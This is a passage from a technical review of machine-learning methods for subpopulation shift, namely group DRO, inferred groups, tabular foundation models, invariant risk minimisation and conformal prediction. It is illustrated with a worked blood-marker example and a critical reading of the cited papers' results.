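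Protecting the worst group tends to reduce average accuracy less for images, where the label is often visible in every group. The Waterbirds dataset pastes photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water, and most waterbirds in the training data appear over water. Jo and colleagues report that an ordinary model had an average accuracy of 97.3 per cent but only 62.6 per cent in the worst group. Group DRO had an average accuracy of 92.7 per cent and 90.6 per cent in the worst group. Both averages weight the groups by their size in the training data. The bird itself looks the same over either background, so one model can do well on all four combinations of bird type and background.

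### Guessing the groups

Group DRO can't protect subgroups that nobody recorded. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) describes two early ways around this. GEORGE (Sohoni and colleagues, 2020) clusters a model's internal representations of the cases within each label, then applies group DRO to the clusters. Just Train Twice (Evan Liu and colleagues, 2021) trains a model in the ordinary way, then trains again with more weight on the cases it got wrong. In Jo and colleagues' comparison on Waterbirds, Just Train Twice had a worst-group accuracy of 83.8 per cent, above the ordinary model's and below that of group DRO with recorded groups.

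Errors do carry information about the hidden group. In the blood marker example, a model that predicts disease whenever the marker is raised is wrong about 220 of 1,000 source patients. Group 1 accounts for 116 of these errors (53 per cent) but only 20 per cent of all patients. If the hospital counts each of the 220 patients three times and refits the model, the predicted probabilities of disease become 0.365 for a raised marker and 0.324 for a normal one, which happen to be close to the true values in the target.

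But if it counts them five times, the predictions become 0.257 and 0.444, which no mixture of the two groups could produce. Without group labels, the hospital can't use its source patients to tell which weight is better. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) point out in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* that many methods that train without group labels still need them to choose their settings.

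Clustering can find meaningful groups in rich data, as it did with chest drains in X-rays. But in the blood marker example, clustering patients within each diagnosis could at best separate raised markers from normal ones. Group DRO would then guard against any mixture of the four combinations of marker and disease, including a complete reversal of the relation. The only model that does so gives every patient a risk of 0.5.

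### Protecting the wrong groups

A developer might choose groups that visibly differ in how accurate the model is for them. Alloula and colleagues tested whether this works, starting with a chest X-ray model that did better for one sex. Balancing the training data by sex hadn't helped. The model was relying on chest drains and wires as signs of disease, and these were distributed differently among men and women.

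The experiments recreated this shift in four datasets: handwritten digits, chest X-rays, photographs of faces and online comments. Each had a label, a shortcut feature and a second attribute. In the X-rays, for example, the label was fluid around the lungs, the shortcut was a pacemaker and the second attribute was the patient's sex. During training, the shortcut matched the label in 95 per cent of cases for one value of the second attribute and 80 per cent for the other. In the test data, all eight combinations of the three were equally common, so the shortcut no longer helped predict the label.

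Alloula and colleagues trained 306 models with different groupings and four correction methods, including group DRO and *resampling*, which draws equally from every group. The table shows the accuracy in the worse of the two groups defined by the second attribute and the gap between those groups, both averaged over group DRO and resampling.

| Groups used in training | Accuracy in the worse group | Gap in points |
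|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 6.4 |
| Random | 69.3% | 7.5 |
| Second attribute | 69.4% | 7.2 |
| Second attribute and label | 69.9% | 7.4 |
| Shortcut | 69.6% | 7.4 |
| Shortcut and label | 77.9% | 3.2 |
| Shortcut, label and second attribute | 79.2% | 2.0 |

Grouping by the second attribute did no better than grouping at random. The small differences among the first five rows are within the variation between training runs. But across all four correction methods and datasets, grouping by the second attribute lowered the overall AUROC in 10 of 16 experiments. Grouping the data by something other than sex alone treated men and women most equally.

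Giving more weight to one sex can only move the agreement between shortcut and label within the range of 80 to 95 per cent, but in the test data it was 50 per cent. Grouping by both shortcut and label allows training to raise the share of cases where the two disagree to half. Alloula and colleagues measured how close each grouping could bring the training mixture to the test mixture, and this distance correlated strongly with performance (between 0.73 and 0.97).

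They also found that splitting useful groups in two at random did little harm, and that wrong group labels mattered only once they affected more than about 10 per cent of cases. The first result doesn't show that every finer division is safe, because a random half of a group has the same distribution as the whole, unlike the four combinations of marker and disease above. The experiments also had a single known shortcut, and identifying that feature is most of a developer's work.

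### Changes within a group

Even correctly chosen groups protect a model only while the kinds of examples within each group stay the same. Jo and colleagues changed the smallest group in three image datasets between training and testing. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs used here to predict hair colour, none of the blond men in the training data wore glasses, and all of those in the test data did. In Waterbirds, the waterbirds over land were waterfowl in training and seabirds in testing. In a dataset of coloured digits, they rotated the group's images by 90 degrees.

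Their own method adds a safety margin to each group. It represents each case $x$ by the output $z(x)$ of the network's second-to-last layer, and trains the model on the worst nearby point instead of on $z(x)$ itself:

$$\min_\theta \max_\beta \sum_g \beta_g\,\mathrm{E}_g\Big[\max_{\lVert z' - z(X)\rVert \le \epsilon_g} \ell\big(f(z'), Y\big)\Big], \qquad \epsilon_g = \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{n_g}}.$$

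A group with fewer training cases $n_g$ gets a wider margin, because a small sample may represent the group badly. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Data | Group DRO, original test | Group DRO, changed group | With margin, original test | With margin, changed group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 73.1 | 65.9 | 73.6 | 71.8 |
| Waterbirds (original test with corrected labels) | 94.1 | 91.7 | 95.1 | 93.7 |
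| CelebA | 89.3 | 59.8 | 90.4 | 72.1 |

The margin helped in all three. On CelebA it lowered average accuracy by about one point, and a loss of 18 points remained there even with the margin. Blond men with glasses are a latent subgroup missing from the source, so the change violates overlap. A margin around the cases that are present can cover a missing subgroup only if that subgroup resembles them.

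### Robust training for tabular foundation models

Kim and colleagues applied inferred groups to *tabular foundation models*, which are trained in advance on many tables. Such a model predicts the label of a new case by comparing that case with labelled examples from the current table. Its *attention weights* determine how much each example counts, and the label with the most attention becomes the most probable prediction.

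In a simulation, four groups made up 45, 45, 5 and 5 per cent of the training data and 25 per cent each of the test data. For a typical case from a rare group, the model TabPFN gave only 23 per cent of its attention to examples from the same group. Kim and colleagues' method, DR-TFM, raised this share to 56 per cent. For a typical case from a common group, DR-TFM lowered the share from 97 to 64 per cent.

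Like GEORGE, the main version clusters the cases within each label and applies group DRO to the clusters. It leaves the model's representations unchanged and trains only a small network, about 0.016 per cent of all parameters, that adjusts the attention weights. Neither the training nor the choice of settings uses true group labels.

The tests used five data tables, on subjects such as income, bank marketing and credit default, as well as census data on income from three states. The figures are worst-group accuracy in per cent.

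| Test | TabPFN | GEORGE | DR-TFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five tables | 47.9 | 62.9 | 72.6 |
| Census income, same state (average of three) | 66.8 | 64.7 | 71.1 |
| Census income, another state (average of three) | 64.2 | 62.9 | 68.3 |
| Census income, Massachusetts only | 77.0 | 68.8 | 70.9 |

The objective matters more than the extra training. When Kim and colleagues adjusted the same small network to minimise average error, worst-group accuracy on the five tables was 47.3 per cent, no better than before. The gain also carried over to four other foundation models. But protecting against an imagined worst case can lower worst-group accuracy, which fell by six points in Massachusetts.

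Part of the large gain on the five tables may come from balancing the labels. Each test group combines an attribute with a label, such as women with high incomes. A model that rarely predicts the less common label does badly in the two groups with that label. It can improve in both by predicting the label more often, without getting any better at identifying who has it. Clustering within each label encourages this. The main comparison doesn't include a model trained only to balance the labels, so it doesn't show how large this effect is. Balancing the labels could also have raised the reported mean accuracy, which rose from 73.8 to 79.3 per cent on the five tables, because that mean gives all four groups equal weight.

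### The dispute over invariance

Another way to prepare for unknown populations is to use only relations that are the same in every training population. *Invariant risk minimisation* looks for a summary of the features for which the same classifier is optimal in every training population. Reddy and colleagues argue that this is the wrong goal when a hidden common cause shifts, because relations specific to each population also contain useful information.

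The blood marker example supports both sides. The relation between marker and disease depends on the mixture, so an invariant model would have to ignore the marker and give everyone a risk of about 0.32. In the source, this raises the error from 0.160 to 0.216, so it does discard useful information. In the target, the error is 0.223, much better than the uncorrected model's 0.277 and nearly the best possible. The marker is useful only to a hospital that knows roughly which mixture it has.

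Reddy and colleagues compared five methods on standard tabular tasks such as predicting hospital readmission and income. In environments absent from the training data, average accuracy over five random choices of settings was 77.0 per cent for boosted decision trees, 73.3 for an ordinary neural network, 72.3 for group DRO and 64.9 for invariant risk minimisation. In a comparison with tuned settings, which covered five of the tasks and left out the decision trees, the neural network reached 80.9 per cent, group DRO 79.6 and invariant risk minimisation 65.5.

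The case against group DRO is weak because the difference is about one point. The gap for invariant risk minimisation is large, but its training seems to have often failed. On the diabetes task, its accuracy averaged 43 per cent with a standard deviation of 32 points between runs. On the income task, it was 60.20 per cent in every run, as if the model had given everyone the same answer. Such failures are a good reason not to use the method, but they provide little evidence about whether invariance is a sensible aim.

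To show that hidden confounding is common, Reddy and colleagues estimated how much $p(X)$, $p(Y)$, $p(X \mid Y)$ and $p(Y \mid X)$ differ between environments, and found that all four differ in all eight datasets. A hidden common cause would produce this pattern, but so would a change in eligibility rules or a different way of measuring the label. They also asked GPT-4o to list possible hidden confounders for each dataset. Because they requested confounders, the answers show only that plausible candidates are easy to name.

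One of the four estimates can't be right. The *conditional mutual information* $I(Y; E \mid X)$ measures how much the environment $E$ reveals about the label of someone whose features are known. It is zero under covariate shift. A yes-or-no label contains at most 1 bit of information, so the environment can't reveal more than that. Yet the reported values are between 1.9 and 2.1 in seven of the eight datasets. The other three estimates imply a different value, because the quantities must satisfy

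$$I(Y; E \mid X) = I(Y; E) + I(X; E \mid Y) - I(X; E).$$

For food stamps, this gives $0.030 + 0.126 - 0.108 = 0.048$ instead of the reported 2.118. Across all eight datasets, the implied values range from 0.02 to 0.42. These smaller values are still compatible with serious changes in $p(Y \mid X)$. In the blood marker example, $I(Y; E \mid X)$ is only about 0.04 with equal numbers of source and target patients.

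The proof of the central theorem assumes two inequalities that, by the same equation, can both hold only if both are equalities. If the features influence the label, these are $I(X; E \mid Y) \geq I(X; E)$ and $I(Y; E) \geq I(Y; E \mid X)$, with a summary of the features in place of $X$. The blood marker example violates the second inequality, since $I(Y; E)$ is about 0.0003. If the label influences the features, the proof reverses both inequalities and has the same problem. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that environment-specific relations are always the better choice.

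Reddy and colleagues also compared different sets of features. With only features that clearly cause the label, the decision trees were 69.9 per cent accurate in new environments. Adding features that arguably cause it raised accuracy to 76.7 per cent, and adding all the others raised it to 77.0. For the neural network, that last step lowered accuracy from 73.8 to 73.3 per cent. These results are good evidence against keeping only the few features known to be causes, but little evidence that features that aren't causes help.

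### Prediction sets with a guaranteed hit rate

A model can also express its uncertainty by giving a set of possible labels. *Conformal prediction* chooses these sets so that they contain the true label at a rate set in advance, such as 90 per cent. The developer needs labelled *calibration* cases that weren't used in training. Each case gets a score for how poorly its true label fits the model's prediction, for example one minus the predicted probability of that label. The threshold is the 90th percentile of these scores, with a small correction for sample size. The set for a new case contains every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

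The guarantee holds for any model, however bad, but only if new patients come from the same distribution as the calibration cases. With the source model in the blood marker example, the threshold is 0.633. Patients with a raised marker get the set "disease or no disease", and those with a normal marker get "no disease". The sets miss only the patients who have the disease and a normal marker, so the hit rate in the source is 91.2 per cent. The hit rate is 93 per cent in group 0 and 84 per cent in group 1, so it falls to 85.8 per cent in the target.

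Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, adjust the threshold to the mixture. If the calibration data record each case's group, a classifier can estimate the share $\hat\lambda_k$ of each group $k$ among the new cases. The threshold $t$ is then the smallest number for which

$$\sum_k \hat\lambda_k\,\frac{m_k(t)}{n_k + 1} \geq 1 - \alpha,$$

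where $n_k$ is the number of calibration cases in group $k$, $m_k(t)$ is how many of them score at most $t$, and $1 - \alpha$ is the desired hit rate. With the true shares of 20 and 80 per cent in the blood marker example, the threshold rises until every patient gets both labels. The hit rate is then 100 per cent, but the sets no longer tell the hospital anything.

Wang and colleagues prove that this version reaches the desired rate if the group classifier is right on average in every possible target mixture. This is a strong condition, although they consider it easy to satisfy. In the blood marker example, a classifier fitted to the source estimates group 1's share of the target at 24 per cent, as in the first round of expectation maximisation. The threshold would not move, and the hit rate would still be 85.8 per cent. The hospital would first have to correct the estimated share, for instance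 by running the remaining rounds. The condition is realistic when the features reveal the group almost completely.

That was probably nearly true in the main experiments, which used ImageNet photographs. The groups were 26 broad categories with three kinds of object each, and the test used 100 random mixtures with a desired hit rate of 95 per cent. The standard method fell short in some mixtures. The adjusted thresholds reached the desired rate in all of them, and exceeded it by far less than a threshold set for the hardest group did.

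If nobody has recorded the groups, Wang and colleagues keep only the calibration cases that most resemble the new one (a tenth of them in this experiment) and weight them by similarity. There is no proof for this version. Its hit rate reached 95 per cent in most of the 100 mixtures, and varied more than with recorded groups but less than with the standard method.

They also used similarity to flag wrong answers from a language model, Llama 3 8B, on a changing mixture of trivia and mathematics questions. The share of wrong answers flagged stayed closer to the desired level than with a single threshold. But trivia and mathematics questions are easy to tell apart, so similar questions nearly always came from the same group, whereas two patients with the same blood marker result may come from different groups.
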